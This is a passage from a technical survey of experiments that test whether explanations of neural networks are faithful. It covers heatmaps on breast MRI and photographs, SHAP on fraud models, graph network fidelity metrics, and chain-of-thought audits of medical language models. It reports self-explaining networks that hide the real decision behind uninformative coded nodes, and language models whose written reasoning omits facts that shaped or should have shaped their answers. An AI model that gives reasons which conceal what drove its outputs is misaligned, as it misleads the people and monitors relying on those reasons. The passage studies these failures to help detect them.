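Their most direct test passed the recurrent network's attention weights to a simpler model that processes each word without its context. On diabetes, the simpler model reached an F1 score of 0.404 with equal weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself, and 0.753 with the recurrent network's weights. It reached only 0.503 with weights from an adversarial network, trained to attend differently while making similar predictions. On anaemia, though, the adversarial weights did as well as the originals (0.932 against 0.931). The experiment is good evidence that attention often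 picks out useful words. It is weaker evidence that attention faithfully explains the recurrent network's predictions, because the simpler model made the predictions in this test.

*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) pointed out that both sides of the debate over attention wanted to know how much each word influenced the output, and asked why anyone would use attention for this when other methods were designed to measure it. The survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) judged that the debate was unlikely to end soon. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, extended the debate to human users and concluded that attention maps were inadequate explanations for them, even on tasks where attention matched feature importance.

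Brunner and colleagues later proved that different attention weights in a transformer can produce identical outputs, so a large weight alone is not evidence of influence. Attention maps have to pass the same tests as any other heatmap, and some do reasonably well.

### The breast MRI experiment

Poolpol and colleagues ran deletion and insertion tests on the breast MRI model described at the start, which had an accuracy of 0.57 on 116 test scans drawn from its 1,022 samples. They compared seven methods: last-layer attention, attention rollout, Grad-CAM, HiResCAM, and three that combine attention with gradients (Grad-SAM, Gradient Attention Rollout and GMAR). They removed patches in steps of 5% and weighted the three classes equally in the average.

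The table shows the deletion scores of the class-specific methods under four ways of removing a patch. Lower is better.

| Ranking | Black patches | White patches | Lowest intensity in the scan | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
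| GMAR | 0.355 | 0.369 | 0.376 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With attention masking, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout were far better than random. With black patches, every method scored between 0.346 and 0.358, and the random ranking scored 0.355. Someone who had tested only with black patches could have concluded that none of the methods worked. (The paper also gives GMAR a second attention-masking score, about 0.445, without explaining the difference.)

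The reason is that filling a patch with black or white hides the tissue but also adds a sharp-edged square of extreme values. Black and white here are −10 and +10, outside the range of any test scan, so the model's confidence may drop because of the square rather than the tissue underneath. When patches were ranked at random, the score was 0.512 with attention masking and 0.355 with black patches, so black squares reduced confidence quickly wherever they fell.

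Attention masking removes a patch without replacing it. The model still has to classify a scan with holes in it, which is also unfamiliar, but the remaining patches keep their original intensities. Another option is to remove the highly ranked pixels from the training images too and retrain the model. This makes the altered images familiar, but the retrained model may rely on different evidence from the original. In an earlier benchmark that used retraining, cited by Poolpol and colleagues, several explanation methods did about as well as ranking pixels at random.

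The choice of replacement also matters for ordinary photographs. *Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that its proposed method beat the next best on a combined insertion and deletion measure by 2.33% with black patches, 4.65% with mean values and 12.50% with random values.

On the breast scans, the order of the two leading methods depended on the measure. Grad-CAM had the better insertion score (0.637, against 0.621 for Gradient Attention Rollout and 0.505 for random ranking), while Gradient Attention Rollout was slightly ahead over the first 30% of deletions. Grad-SAM clearly beat random ranking at deletion, where removing its top patches lowered the model's confidence. It did not clearly beat random ranking at insertion, where restoring those patches first did little to bring the confidence back. Its insertion score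 was 0.525, and the confidence intervals overlapped.

Last-layer attention and rollout produce maps that do not depend on the class. They scored 0.407 and 0.413 at deletion, worse than Grad-CAM's 0.336, but a class-agnostic version of Grad-CAM scored 0.475. Poolpol and colleagues infer that part of the gradient methods' advantage comes from information about the class rather than from a better way of tracing influence. Averaging the maps over the classes may also have damaged them in other ways, and the researchers do not claim that their procedure is the best.

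The maps' appearance did not predict these scores well. In the paper's malignant example, all the class-specific methods highlighted the lesion, and Grad-CAM's map was the most diffuse of these, even though the method had good results.

The experiment covered only one task and one architecture, and the model was often wrong. The researchers argue that an explanation method should be as faithful to a bad model as to a good one. This is true by definition, but they accept that the methods might rank differently on a stronger model.

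### Benchmarks across architectures

Researchers developed and tested most heatmap methods on convolutional networks, and the results carry over poorly to transformers. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, August 2026) applied 13 methods to one convolutional network and seven transformers, using the same 1,000 photographs throughout. The paper does not propose a method of its own.

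One of its measures is the pointing game, which counts how often the brightest pixel of a map falls inside a box around the object. Grad-CAM succeeded on 98% of images with the convolutional network and 93% with ViT-Base. It succeeded on only 55% with EfficientViT-B2, a transformer that replaces softmax attention with a linear calculation that needs less computation. A random point would have succeeded on 61%. The correlation between two models' rankings of the methods averaged 0.35 across all pairs of models, where 1 means identical rankings. The models ranged from about 9 to 88 million parameters, so some of the disagreement may come from differences in size.

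The pointing game measures plausibility more than faithfulness. If a model recognises boats by the water around them, a faithful map should highlight the water instead of the boat. The game is also easy because the objects are large and central, so a fixed blob in the middle of the frame scores extremely well. When Nishankar and colleagues used exact outlines instead of boxes, none of the six methods they measured placed more than 60% of its total score on the object, compared with 18% for a random map. Grad-CAM on the Swin transformer fell from a perfect score to 51%.

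The benchmark's main test of faithfulness, Faithfulness Correlation, could not separate the methods. It changes random sets of pixels and checks whether their attributions predict the change in the output. The average correlations ranged from −0.072 to 0.085, and the differences between methods were consistent with chance (p = 0.57). However, each of the 20 trials per image changed only 224 of the 50,176 pixels (less than 0.5%), which may be too few to affect a robust model. The result is therefore a reason to distrust the test at these settings, and Nishankar and colleagues limit their conclusion in the same way. Removing whole patches did separate the methods in the breast MRI study.

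In September, four of the five researchers behind the benchmark published a stronger claim. Nishankar and colleagues reported that none of 14 earlier methods was reliable across all families of vision transformers. The same paper proposed their own method, HiLRP, and the claim rests largely on the pointing game. Some of the failures are clear. Grad-CAM performs very poorly on EfficientViT, and rollout cannot run on most of the newer designs. But LIME scored between 80% and 90% on all eight transformers in the paper's results, so whether any earlier method counts as reliable depends on how high a score one requires.

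HiLRP averaged about 91% on those transformers, against 86% for LIME. It scored only 70% on ViT-Base, where Grad-CAM reached 93%. HiLRP's pixel scores are meant to add up to the model's output, but on five models they added up to between 13% and 77% of it.

Comparing explanations with estimated Shapley values for image regions comes closer to testing faithfulness. On EfficientViT-B2, the correlation with these values was 0.417 for HiLRP and 0.077 for Grad-CAM. On a Swin model, the two methods were almost equal, at 0.528 for HiLRP and 0.515 for Grad-CAM. These figures come from 50 images.

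The two papers disagree about why Grad-CAM fails on EfficientViT. The September paper attributes the failure to the lack of a final grid of features. In August, the researchers had found a 7 × 7 grid, the same size as Swin's but with much more uniform values. The August account is more convincing because it rests on a direct measurement.

Papers that propose a method usually report that it wins, and small differences in the test can decide the winner. *What Helps---and What Hurts* (2026) introduces BiCAM and tests it by removing all 196 patches of each photograph in two orders, most important first and least important first. On ImageNet, BiCAM beat an earlier method called AGCAM on the difference between the two resulting curves (0.382 against 0.369). AGCAM was slightly better on the ordinary deletion test, which uses only the most-important-first order (0.161 against 0.165, where lower is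 better).

### Four models of card fraud

The same kind of test works on tables of numbers. *When Does Shapley-Guided Ensembling Help?* (Uddin, 2026) compares a set of decision trees (XGBoost), a recurrent network (LSTM), a transformer and a graph neural network on 590,540 card transactions. Uddin trained the models on earlier transactions and tested them on later ones. He mainly wanted to evaluate a scheme that combines two models according to how well their explanations agree. The scheme brought no detectable improvement, and Uddin withdraws the results reported for it in an earlier version of the paper.

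Uddin used SHAP-type methods to score the same 445 columns of data for 2,000 test transactions, half of them fraudulent. Uddin then replaced the ten highest-scoring columns with values from random training transactions and measured how much of the gap between the model's output and its average output for such transactions disappeared.

| Model | Detection (PR-AUC) | Effect lost without the top ten columns, fraud cases | Agreement of feature rankings after retraining | Overlap of top ten after 1% noise |
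|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees | 0.50 | 56% | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Recurrent network | 0.35 | 38% | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Transformer | 0.38 | 40% | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Graph neural network | 0.38 | 36% | 0.83 | 0.99 |

PR-AUC summarises precision over all alert thresholds, and random guessing would score about 0.03 here. Replacing ten random columns removed only about 2% of the effect, so the explanations did identify columns that mattered. But an analyst who saw only the transformer's top ten columns would miss about 60% of what raised the alert.

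The trees had the most complete short explanations, but their top ten features changed most when Uddin added slight noise to the data. The recurrent network gave the most consistent explanations after retraining but was the worst at detecting fraud, so consistent explanations are not a sign of an accurate model. These differences are also hard to attribute to architecture alone, because the trees and the neural networks needed different versions of SHAP with different baselines. Replacing ten columns at random can also produce transactions that could never occur, just as covering part of an image with a black patch can produce an unrealistic image.

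The graph network linked each transaction to earlier ones from the same card, or from the same billing region and product type. Uddin held all the messages from these neighbours fixed and explained only the transaction's own columns, so the analysis does not show what the graph contributed. If a circle of payments like the one in the earlier example had triggered an alert, the explanation would not show that circle. The transformer read up to 16 transactions from a card's history, and the analysis held that history fixed too, so a suspicious run of small purchases would also be missing from the explanation.

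The links in this dataset may not have contained much to explain. An otherwise identical network without any links detected fraud slightly better (0.393 against 0.376), although the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. These scores measure average performance, so the links could still have decided individual alerts.

### What a good deletion score justifies

Suppose a hospital repeats the attention-masking test on its own model and gets 0.336 for Grad-CAM and 0.512 for a random ranking. The hospital can conclude that the patches Grad-CAM ranks highly affect this model's output more, on average, than random patches do. It also has a reason to prefer Grad-CAM to a method that scores 0.45 on the same model with the same masking.

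A comparison between models is much less informative. In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), attention rollout on a small vision transformer had less than half the deletion score of the convolutional networks. The model and the explanation method both differed, so the lower score may only reflect that the transformer lost confidence faster as pixels were removed. Under small changes to the input, the transformer's explanations were typically slightly less stable than the convolutional networks' explanations, but varied less in stability from image to image. The paper warns that stability alone does not imply faithfulness.

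The score does not show which feature of a patch mattered. If one patch contains both the irregular outline of a lesion and its rapid uptake of contrast agent, removing the patch removes both. If the model relies on a shortcut such as the scanner's band, a heatmap of that band will get an excellent score. The curve also cannot show that either of two lesions was sufficient on its own, because confidence falls only after both are removed.

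Even if the average over 116 scans is good, the heatmap can also be no better than random on some of them. The hospital can check for this by running the deletion test on the patient's scan and comparing the curve with those of several random deletion orders. Deleting in steps of 5% takes about 20 runs of the model for each order.

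## Experiments that test explanations of graph networks

Tests of graph explanations work much like the deletion tests for heatmaps. The problem that black patches caused on breast scans is worse here, because removing bonds from a molecule often leaves a structure that could not exist.

### Fidelity scores

Most papers report two fidelity scores. Let G be the graph, S the explanatory subgraph, and P the probability that the network gives to ŷ, the label it predicted for G. Following *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*, the scores are

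$$\mathrm{Fid}^+=P(\hat y\mid G)-P(\hat y\mid G\setminus S),\qquad \mathrm{Fid}^-=P(\hat y\mid G)-P(\hat y\mid S)$$

Fidelity+ is the change after removing the explanation, so a high value suggests that the explanation is necessary. Fidelity− is the change after keeping only the explanation, so a value near or below zero suggests that it is sufficient. In the payment example, where A, B and C pass money in a circle and A also receives a salary, the scores are:

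| Explanation | P(fraud) without it | Fidelity+ | P(fraud) with only it | Fidelity− |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The circle | 0.02 | 0.86 | 0.95 | −0.07 |
| A's payment to B | 0.02 | 0.86 | 0.05 | 0.83 |
| The salary | 0.95 | −0.07 | 0.02 | 0.86 |
| All four edges | 0.05 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.00 |

Any single payment in the circle gets the same Fidelity+ as the whole circle, because removing it stops the alert. The full graph does almost as well as the circle on both scores, so only explanations of similar size can be compared fairly.

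The formula behind this example gives a sensible answer for any combination of edges, but a trained network may not. Suppose a network was trained on graphs with about 25 nodes and labels almost any tiny graph "cycle". Every small fragment of a cycle graph then preserves the label and gets an excellent Fidelity−, whether or not the network used that fragment to classify the full graph. Fidelity+ can also be misleading. It can be too high because the remaining graph is so unlike the training graphs that confidence falls no matter which part the researcher removed. It can be too low because the network returns the original label by default, even after the part it relied on is gone.

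*Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) gives an example from BA-2Motifs, a popular artificial dataset of 1,000 graphs. Each is a random graph with a five-node motif attached, either a cycle or a "house" (a square with a triangular roof), and the motif determines the label. For one graph, the motif scored −0.012 on Fidelity+ and −0.036 on Fidelity−. A deliberately wrong subgraph scored slightly better on both, at −0.010 and −0.052. The paper's alternative removes random selections of edges instead of everything at once, which keeps the altered graphs closer to the training data. On this version the motif scored better on both measures, with 0.169 and 0.002, compared with 0.009 and 0.103 for the wrong subgraph.

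The same weakness affects explainers such as GNNExplainer, which search for a small subgraph that keeps the original label. *Towards Faithful and Consistent Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) argues that matching the label is not enough to filter out spurious subgraphs. It also requires the network's internal vectors for the subgraph to resemble those for the whole graph.

### Masks that shrink the messages

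Part of the problem comes from the soft masks that explainers use to remove edges. A mask shrinks an edge's message, which removes information but also makes the total signal smaller. In a graph with 25 edges and equally strong messages, keeping a five-edge motif leaves 20% of the signal's original size in the first layer. Later layers then receive vectors on a scale that was rare in training.

Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *NICE*, separated the effect of masking from the quality of the explanations by starting from the known correct subgraph. Masking the rest of the graph still moved the network's internal representation far from the original. They proved that masking always reduces message size if the masked edges carry any signal, and measured a gap that widened from layer to layer.

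Their remedy replaces a masked message with a random vector of the same length, which removes the information but keeps the average size the same. This solves the problem of scale, but the network never saw random messages in training either. Size can also be evidence. A network that decides by counting neighbours should react when the sum shrinks, and a test that holds the size constant may hide this reaction.

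### Agreement with a planted motif

Many benchmarks avoid altering graphs by using data with a known cause for each label, such as the motifs in BA-2Motifs, and measuring how well the explanation overlaps with that cause. This measure is reliable only if the network used the planted cause.

BA-2Motifs shows how that assumption can fail. A house has six edges and a five-node cycle has five. The graphs have 25 nodes and 25.49 edges on average, which fits 25 edges for graphs with a cycle and 26 for graphs with a house. A network could therefore label every graph correctly by counting edges. A faithful explanation of such a network would give every edge equal weight, but the benchmark would score it as wrong and give a perfect score to an unfaithful explanation that highlighted the house. The argument for the robust fidelity score also rests on the unproven assumption that the motif was the correct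 explanation for that network.

Researchers have known of such problems for some time. *B-cos GNNs* (Groß, Solanki and Wolf, 2026) cites work showing that many standard benchmarks have trivial solutions or several redundant causes. It also cites an evaluation in which several popular explainers did no better than a random ranking of edges, despite strong overlap scores.

Overlap can still reveal a poor explainer if the network has clearly learned the task. Luo, Yin and colleagues compared methods on eight datasets. The table gives F1 scores (%) for five sets of molecules with known answers.

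| Dataset | Random | GNNExplainer | PGExplainer | Gradient saliency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutag | 20.1 | 31.8 | 51.7 | 49.0 |
| Benzene | 30.8 | 25.9 | 65.0 | 47.3 |
| Alkane | 8.9 | 32.2 | 26.4 | 0.0 |
| Fluoride | 24.5 | 31.0 | 61.8 | 48.1 |
| Indole | 29.5 | 42.2 | 46.7 | 50.0 |

GNNExplainer did worse than chance on benzene rings, and plain gradients missed the alkane groups completely. No method in the table was best everywhere, so a good result on one chemical group is weak evidence about another. The paper's own method improved average recall by 8.67% over the best competitor, meaning that its explanations agreed better with the known answer.

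Explanations also vary when developers retrain the network. Groß and colleagues trained five conventional networks on BA-2Motifs from different random seeds, and all five classified every test graph correctly. The overlap between GNNExplainer's top nodes and the motif (shared nodes divided by all nodes in either set) averaged 0.57, with a standard deviation of 0.14 between runs. On a set of molecules, the overlap averaged 0.36, with a standard deviation of 0.11. Some of this variation may reflect real differences between the networks.

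Molecular benchmarks are also limited for anyone who works with payments, because transfers have a direction and chemical bonds don't. If A pays B, B pays C and A also pays C, the three accounts form a triangle but no money returns to A. An explainer that gives one score to each pair of linked accounts would draw this harmless pattern exactly like the suspicious circle in which C pays A.

### Explanations as training advice

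Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026), in *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, ask whether an explanation identifies the true cause of the label. They train a new network with a loss function that discourages it from reacting to nodes outside the explanation. Because a true cause should still predict the label when other properties of the graphs change, they test the network on graphs of a different kind, such as heavier molecules. The Explanation-Generalization Score is the percentage improvement over a network trained without this guidance. For example, a rise in balanced accuracy from 0.70 to 0.75 gives a score of 7.1.

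The experiment used 11,200 trained networks across two artificial and two molecular datasets, four architectures and eight explainers. Guidance from the known correct answer improved one architecture, the graph attention network, by 0.01% to 10.58% across the reported conditions. On the mutagenicity data, most explainers also helped, but much less than the known answer did, and one gradient method made the network worse under two of the four shifts. On artificial graphs with planted triangles, many explainers scored exactly zero because the procedure had reduced their output to a three-node path, which occurs almost everywhere in a graph and so gave the new network no guidance.

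Zhang and colleagues report the best of the three available test ranges for each condition, which makes positive scores more likely. For one architecture, even the expert annotations lowered performance on two ranges of a molecular dataset. Zhang and colleagues suggest the annotations may miss some of the predictive evidence.

This score measures something different from fidelity. If a network relies on a shortcut, a faithful explanation of it should score badly, because another network trained on the shortcut should fail under new conditions. A high score is therefore useful to a chemist looking for the cause of toxicity, but not to a developer debugging the original network.

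### Tests of counterfactual edits

It is easy to check whether a counterfactual explainer's edit changes the label, by running the network on the edited graph. Validity is the share of inputs for which the explainer finds an edit that does so. According to Villia and colleagues, developers of explainers that can add edges had mostly compared them with weak baselines, explainers that only delete edges.

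Their comparison covers seven graph classification datasets and four node classification datasets. One is a variant of BA-2Motifs in which a third of the graphs contain a motif with one edge missing and form a separate class. Turning the incomplete motif into a house or a cycle requires adding an edge, so an explainer that only deletes should fail if the network recognises the complete motifs.

High validity can also be easy to achieve. Villia and colleagues note that an exhaustive search over small edits often produces implausible graphs. They left out the random baseline because, when the task is to label one node, random edits near that node are quite likely to change its label, especially inside a planted motif.

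### Networks that select their own explanation

Some researchers try to avoid post-hoc methods by building the explanation into the network. The most common design of self-explaining graph network has two parts:

$$f(G)=g(e(G))$$

The extractor e reads the whole graph and selects a subgraph, and the classifier g predicts the label from that subgraph. Since g receives nothing else, the subgraph seems to explain the decision completely. An early test, *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (2023), found that faithfulness depended heavily on the dataset and concluded that it was hard to call these networks faithful by design.

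In *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them* (ICLR 2026), Azzolin, Teso and colleagues identified a fundamental reason, which is that the extractor can work out the answer itself and pass it to the classifier in coded form.

In their example, every graph contains red and blue nodes, plus one green and one violet node that are connected to nothing. The label is positive if there are more blue nodes than red ones, and negative otherwise. If a graph has five red nodes and three blue ones, the extractor e counts them and selects the green node because there are more red ones. If there were more blue nodes, it would select the violet node. The classifier has learned that green means negative and violet means positive, so it always gives the correct answer. The user is shown the green node as the reason for the negative label, although every graph contains a green node, whatever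 its label. The extractor determined the label by counting the red and blue nodes, but the explanation includes none of them.

Their theorem shows that training can reward this behaviour. It assumes that the graph fully determines the label, and that the extractor marks each node as either relevant or irrelevant and always selects at least one. It also assumes an anchor set, which contains a different node for each class, all of which appear in every graph. Under these conditions, an extractor that selects only anchor nodes and a classifier that decodes the label from them can together achieve the lowest possible expected loss. The result covers five published designs: GSAT, LRI, CAL, GMT-lin and SMGNN.

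SMGNN shows why, since its loss includes a penalty of λ times the fraction of nodes selected. The example graph has ten nodes, so selecting the green one adds λ/10 to the loss. An explanation that guarantees the negative label, whichever other nodes are removed, needs three red nodes and adds 3λ/10. The classification error is zero in both cases, so the explanation that guarantees the label has the higher loss.

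The theorem also extends from single nodes to small subgraphs that need not occur in every graph. Uninformative subgraphs can still do at least as well as the real evidence if they are no larger than that evidence. For example, almost every organic molecule contains carbon and hydrogen, which could serve as this kind of code.

The theorem proves that such solutions exist, but not that training finds them. Azzolin and colleagues therefore trained three designs in the normal way, with settings that favoured small explanations. On images of handwritten digits converted to graphs, SMGNN reached 86.8% accuracy while its explanations highlighted the background. GSAT reached 94.7% on the same images and highlighted the digits. DIR, which the theorem does not cover, keeps a fixed share of the nodes. It classified 98.0% of the coloured graphs correctly with explanations limited to 1% of the nodes.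 In a run that the researchers examined closely, it selected the violet node for one class and usually a single blue node for the other. Normal training can therefore lead to this failure, depending on the design, the data and how strongly the settings favour small explanations.

A developer who controls the training can also induce such explanations deliberately, with little or no loss of accuracy.

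### How often the tests notice

Researchers can test faithfulness metrics on explanations they know to be unfaithful. Azzolin and colleagues took networks whose explanations pointed to irrelevant nodes and measured the share of these explanations that each metric rejected. Ideally, this share, called the rejection ratio, would be 100% here. A sufficiency metric rejects an explanation if at least one permitted alteration outside the explanation changes the prediction or makes it highly uncertain. A necessity metric rejects an explanation if damaging it leaves the prediction unchanged.

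Their own metric, the Extension Sufficiency Test (EST), keeps the explanation R and considers every graph between R and the full graph G:

$$\mathrm{EST}(R,G)=\max_{R\subseteq G'\subseteq G} d\big(f(G),f(G')\big)$$

where d measures the difference between two outputs. In practice the test draws 50 random graphs, each with about half of the other nodes and edges removed. The table gives the range over the three designs, in per cent. "Swap" replaces everything outside the explanation with material from another graph that has the same label.

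| Data | Fidelity+ | Fidelity− | Robust Fidelity− | Swap | EST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenic molecules (MUTAG) | 4–5 | 21–70 | 70–75 | 99 | 94–97 |
| Digits | 38–58 | 65–93 | 99 | 99 | 100 |
| Coloured nodes | 15–27 | 12–32 | 0–11 | 0–3 | 48–49 |
| Tweets | 9–44 | 8–51 | 4–14 | 7–14 | 49–62 |

On MUTAG, Fidelity+ accepted about 95% of the explanations even though all of them were unfaithful. The classifier depends on its code, so removing the selected atoms disturbs the prediction, which the metric counts as a success. Combining Fidelity+ with Fidelity− does not always help. In the graph with five red and three blue nodes, keeping only the green node leaves a tie of zero red and zero blue, and the network still predicts negative. Removing the green node leaves the classifier without a clear prediction. The green node therefore passes as both sufficient and necessary. EST can detect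 that this explanation is unfaithful by keeping the green node together with the violet node, the three blue nodes and one red node, which turns the prediction positive.

EST's ratio of about 50% on the coloured graphs mostly reflects the limited number of random draws, so it does not mean that half of those explanations were acceptable. With 42 blue and 38 red nodes, removing each node with a probability of one half removes the blue majority about 37% of the time, so at least one of 50 draws will almost certainly do so. With 60 blue and 20 red nodes, the chance is about four in a million per draw. More draws raised the ratio to about 65%, while the other metrics levelled off at around 17% or did not improve. Something similar probably happens with tweets, since a tweet with several angry words stays negative after most random deletions.

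A metric could also reach 100% by rejecting everything. To check for this, the researchers built networks whose explanations contained all the relevant nodes. EST rejected 1% to 7% of these explanations, but the swap metric rejected 35% to 93%, so its 99% on MUTAG is much less impressive than it looks. The check covered only the coloured graphs and the digits, where the researchers knew which nodes were relevant. EST's false-alarm rate on molecules is unknown. It may be high, because a molecule missing half its atoms is unlike anything in the training data. Azzolin and colleagues accept this risk because they prefer false alarms to missed deceptions. EST also cannot detect irrelevant nodes that accompany the real evidence, so it passes an explanation that consists of the whole graph. GSAT produced such explanations on tweets and had a rejection ratio of zero.

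The same study provides the clearest evidence against judging explanations by their appearance. Two networks labelled almost every digit correctly in images whose corner colours matched the label. Their explanations showed the digit, as a person would expect, and left out the corner colours. When the researchers gave the corners the colours of another digit, accuracy fell from about 100% to 0.1% for one network and 3.4% for the other, so both had depended on the colours. EST rejected only about half of these explanations (51% and 54%). In a medical network, the equivalent of the corner colour might be a patient's ethnicity or the hospital's code.

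### Running the network on its own explanation

A simpler check is to feed the selected subgraph back into the network. If the subgraph contains everything that mattered, the extractor should select it again. In *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026) report that four representative designs fail this test on BA-2Motifs. The scores of motif edges stay mostly stable between the two passes, but the scores of some irrelevant edges change a lot.

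They attribute the changes to message passing. The extractor scores an edge from the vectors of its end nodes. These vectors depend on messages from neighbouring nodes, and those messages are weaker on the second pass. They hypothesize that the network learns a stable signal for edges it treats as important or clearly unimportant, while the scores of the remaining edges depend on the surrounding nodes and edges.

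Their correction lowers the score of any edge that changes:

$$\tilde m=\max\big(0,\,(1-\eta\,|m_1-m_2|)\,m_1\big)$$

Here m₁ and m₂ are the scores from the two passes, and η sets the strength. Suppose an irrelevant edge scores 0.9 and then 0.3, while a motif edge scores 0.8 both times. With η = 1, the irrelevant edge drops to 0.36 and the motif edge stays at 0.8, so the motif edge now correctly ranks higher. The method needs no retraining and added 4–6% to the computing time in the experiments.

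However, consistency is weaker than faithfulness. In the coloured example, a network that receives only the green node has a tie, selects green again and passes the test. The violet node would fail because the same tie would then give the wrong label. The test can expose some coded explanations, but a network can be perfectly consistent and still select an irrelevant node.

Tai and colleagues also found that a very strong size penalty reduced SMGNN's accuracy on BA-2Motifs from about 95–97% to 81% and made even the scores of motif edges sensitive to their surroundings. Earlier work found that when the penalty is too weak, such networks include redundant edges in their explanations.

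### B-cos graph networks

B-cos networks have no separate extractor in which the real reasoning could stay hidden. Groß and colleagues replace the usual layers with units that respond strongly only when the input points in the same direction as the unit's weights. For an input vector x and a weight vector ŵ of length 1, the output is

$$\|x\|\,|\cos(x,\hat w)|^{B}\,\mathrm{sgn}(\cos(x,\hat w))=\big(|\cos(x,\hat w)|^{B-1}\,\hat w\big)\cdot x$$

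B is a setting that controls how strict the unit is, and Groß and colleagues mostly use 2. The right-hand side is a weighted sum whose weights depend on the input. Adding up neighbours' vectors and stacking layers both preserve this form, so for any given graph, the whole network is equivalent to a single matrix multiplied by the node features. This product directly gives each feature's share of the output, and the shares add up exactly to the score.

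Groß and colleagues tested their method on three datasets with known answers, and its top-ranked nodes overlapped with those answers by 0.84, 0.96 and 0.91. The overlaps were 0.57, 0.36 and 0.34 for GNNExplainer, and 0.54, 0.83 and 0.63 for integrated gradients. These two methods explained conventional networks, so the comparison reflects both the quality of the explanations and differences in what the networks learned. Groß and colleagues state that overlap measures plausibility, and they base their argument for faithfulness on the exact decomposition. Their method took about a millisecond per explanation, compared with roughly 300 for GNNExplainer.

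The B-cos network performed somewhat worse than the conventional one on real molecules. The F1 score fell from 0.80 to 0.72 on a set of 4,110 compounds screened for activity against lung cancer, and from 0.79 to 0.73 on a set screened for HIV inhibition. The B-cos network did better than the conventional one on the digit graphs.

As with integrated gradients and SHAP, an exact sum does not show what would happen if the input changed. For example, suppose a unit has B = 2, weights (1, 0) and input (3, 4). The input has length 5 and its cosine with the weights is 0.6, so the output is 5 × 0.6² = 1.8. The decomposition assigns all 1.8 to the first feature and nothing to the second. But setting the second feature to zero raises the output to 3, because the input then points exactly along the weights. The second feature lowers the output by reducing the input-dependent weight of the first. Conventional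 networks built from piecewise-linear units allow a similar rewriting, so Groß and colleagues base the value of their explanations on the alignment between weights and inputs as well as on exactness.

The decomposition also covers only nodes and their features. In the payment network, the transfers would affect the matrix but receive no scores. If accounts A, B and C all ranked highly, an investigator might notice the circle between them, but the scores would not show whether the circle or the accounts' own features had raised the alert. The method currently requires networks in which each node adds up its neighbours' messages, which rules out graph attention networks and graph transformers. Even if the decomposition describes a shortcut exactly, it does not identify it as a shortcut.

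## Experiments on language models' written reasons and internal mechanisms

A language model can write out reasons for its answer. If someone asks which drug prevents mountain sickness, it may write several sentences about the illness and the candidate drugs before it names one. Researchers call this text a chain of thought. The text is also model output, and the way the model generates it does not guarantee that it matches the computation behind the answer, even though it reads like an explanation.

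Unlike a heatmap, which is produced after the prediction, a chain of thought written before the answer can affect that answer. This is possible because a language model writes one token at a time, and each new token can draw on all the earlier ones. The question can then influence the answer directly or through the chain. The chain may therefore be a necessary part of the calculation, or it may be a commentary that has no effect on the answer.

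A chain of thought can determine the answer and still omit the real reason for it. Suppose a model responds to the faint scanner band at the edge of a breast scan by writing "there is an irregular mass", then derives the label "malignant" from that sentence. Changing the sentence would change the label, but the band that caused the sentence appears nowhere in the text.

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe what a chain of thought needs to be faithful. Its steps must matter to the conclusion, the conclusion must depend on those steps and not on a hidden cause, and the chain must disclose every critical cause. They add that the steps should be sound, but apply this less strictly because a faithful account of bad reasoning would include the errors.

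Most experiments change something and then check both the answer and the new chain:

| Change | If the answer changes | If the answer stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a finding that the chain cites | The answer depends on the finding, or the gap in the text disturbed the model | The finding was unnecessary, or other findings were enough |
| Corrupt or shorten the chain | The answer depends on the chain's text | The model did not need that text, or worked around the damage |
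| Change a clinical fact in the question | The answer depends on the fact, and the new chain should normally mention it | The fact was irrelevant, or the model ignored it |
| Add a hint that favours one option | The hint had an effect, and a chain that omits it is incomplete | The hint had no visible effect |

### An audit of 14 models on medical questions

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, combined several of these tests. They used 200 questions from each of four sets of multiple-choice medical questions and 30 kinds of edit, and the models generated about 364,000 answers. They tested 14 models: nine open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, two open models trained for longer reasoning, and the closed models GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5.

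One question asked which drug prevents acute mountain sickness. After the researchers changed "acute" to "chronic", Llama-3.1-8B still wrote about acute mountain sickness and still chose acetazolamide.

For the main measurement, Xu and colleagues made edits of this type by reversing a description of severity, negating a finding (from "reports fever" to "does not report fever"), or changing the patient's age or sex. They then checked whether the new chain mentioned the new fact and whether the answer changed. They report that in 72.9% of cases the chain did not mention the new fact and the answer stayed the same. The chain mentioned the new fact in 10.5% of cases, and both the mention and a changed answer occurred in 2.9% of all cases. The remaining entries below were calculated by subtraction.

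| | Answer unchanged | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Chain mentions the new fact | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| Chain does not mention it | 72.9% | 16.6% |

These figures cover only the 11 open models, because the researchers had not stored the closed models' chains.

Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions, and both considered the original answer still defensible for 98.5% of them, so a model that left its answer unchanged was usually not mistaken. The criticism of the models therefore depends on what their chains omitted. Xu and colleagues argue that a faithful chain should mention a changed clinical fact even when the answer stays the same. This standard is demanding, because a sound justification for setting a broken wrist need not mention that the patient no longer reports a fever.

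A second language model also judged the chains by meaning instead of matching words, and the rate barely changed (74.3%), so paraphrase does not explain the result. But neither method can detect a fact that influenced the model without appearing in the text, so 72.9% is not the share of chains that were unfaithful.

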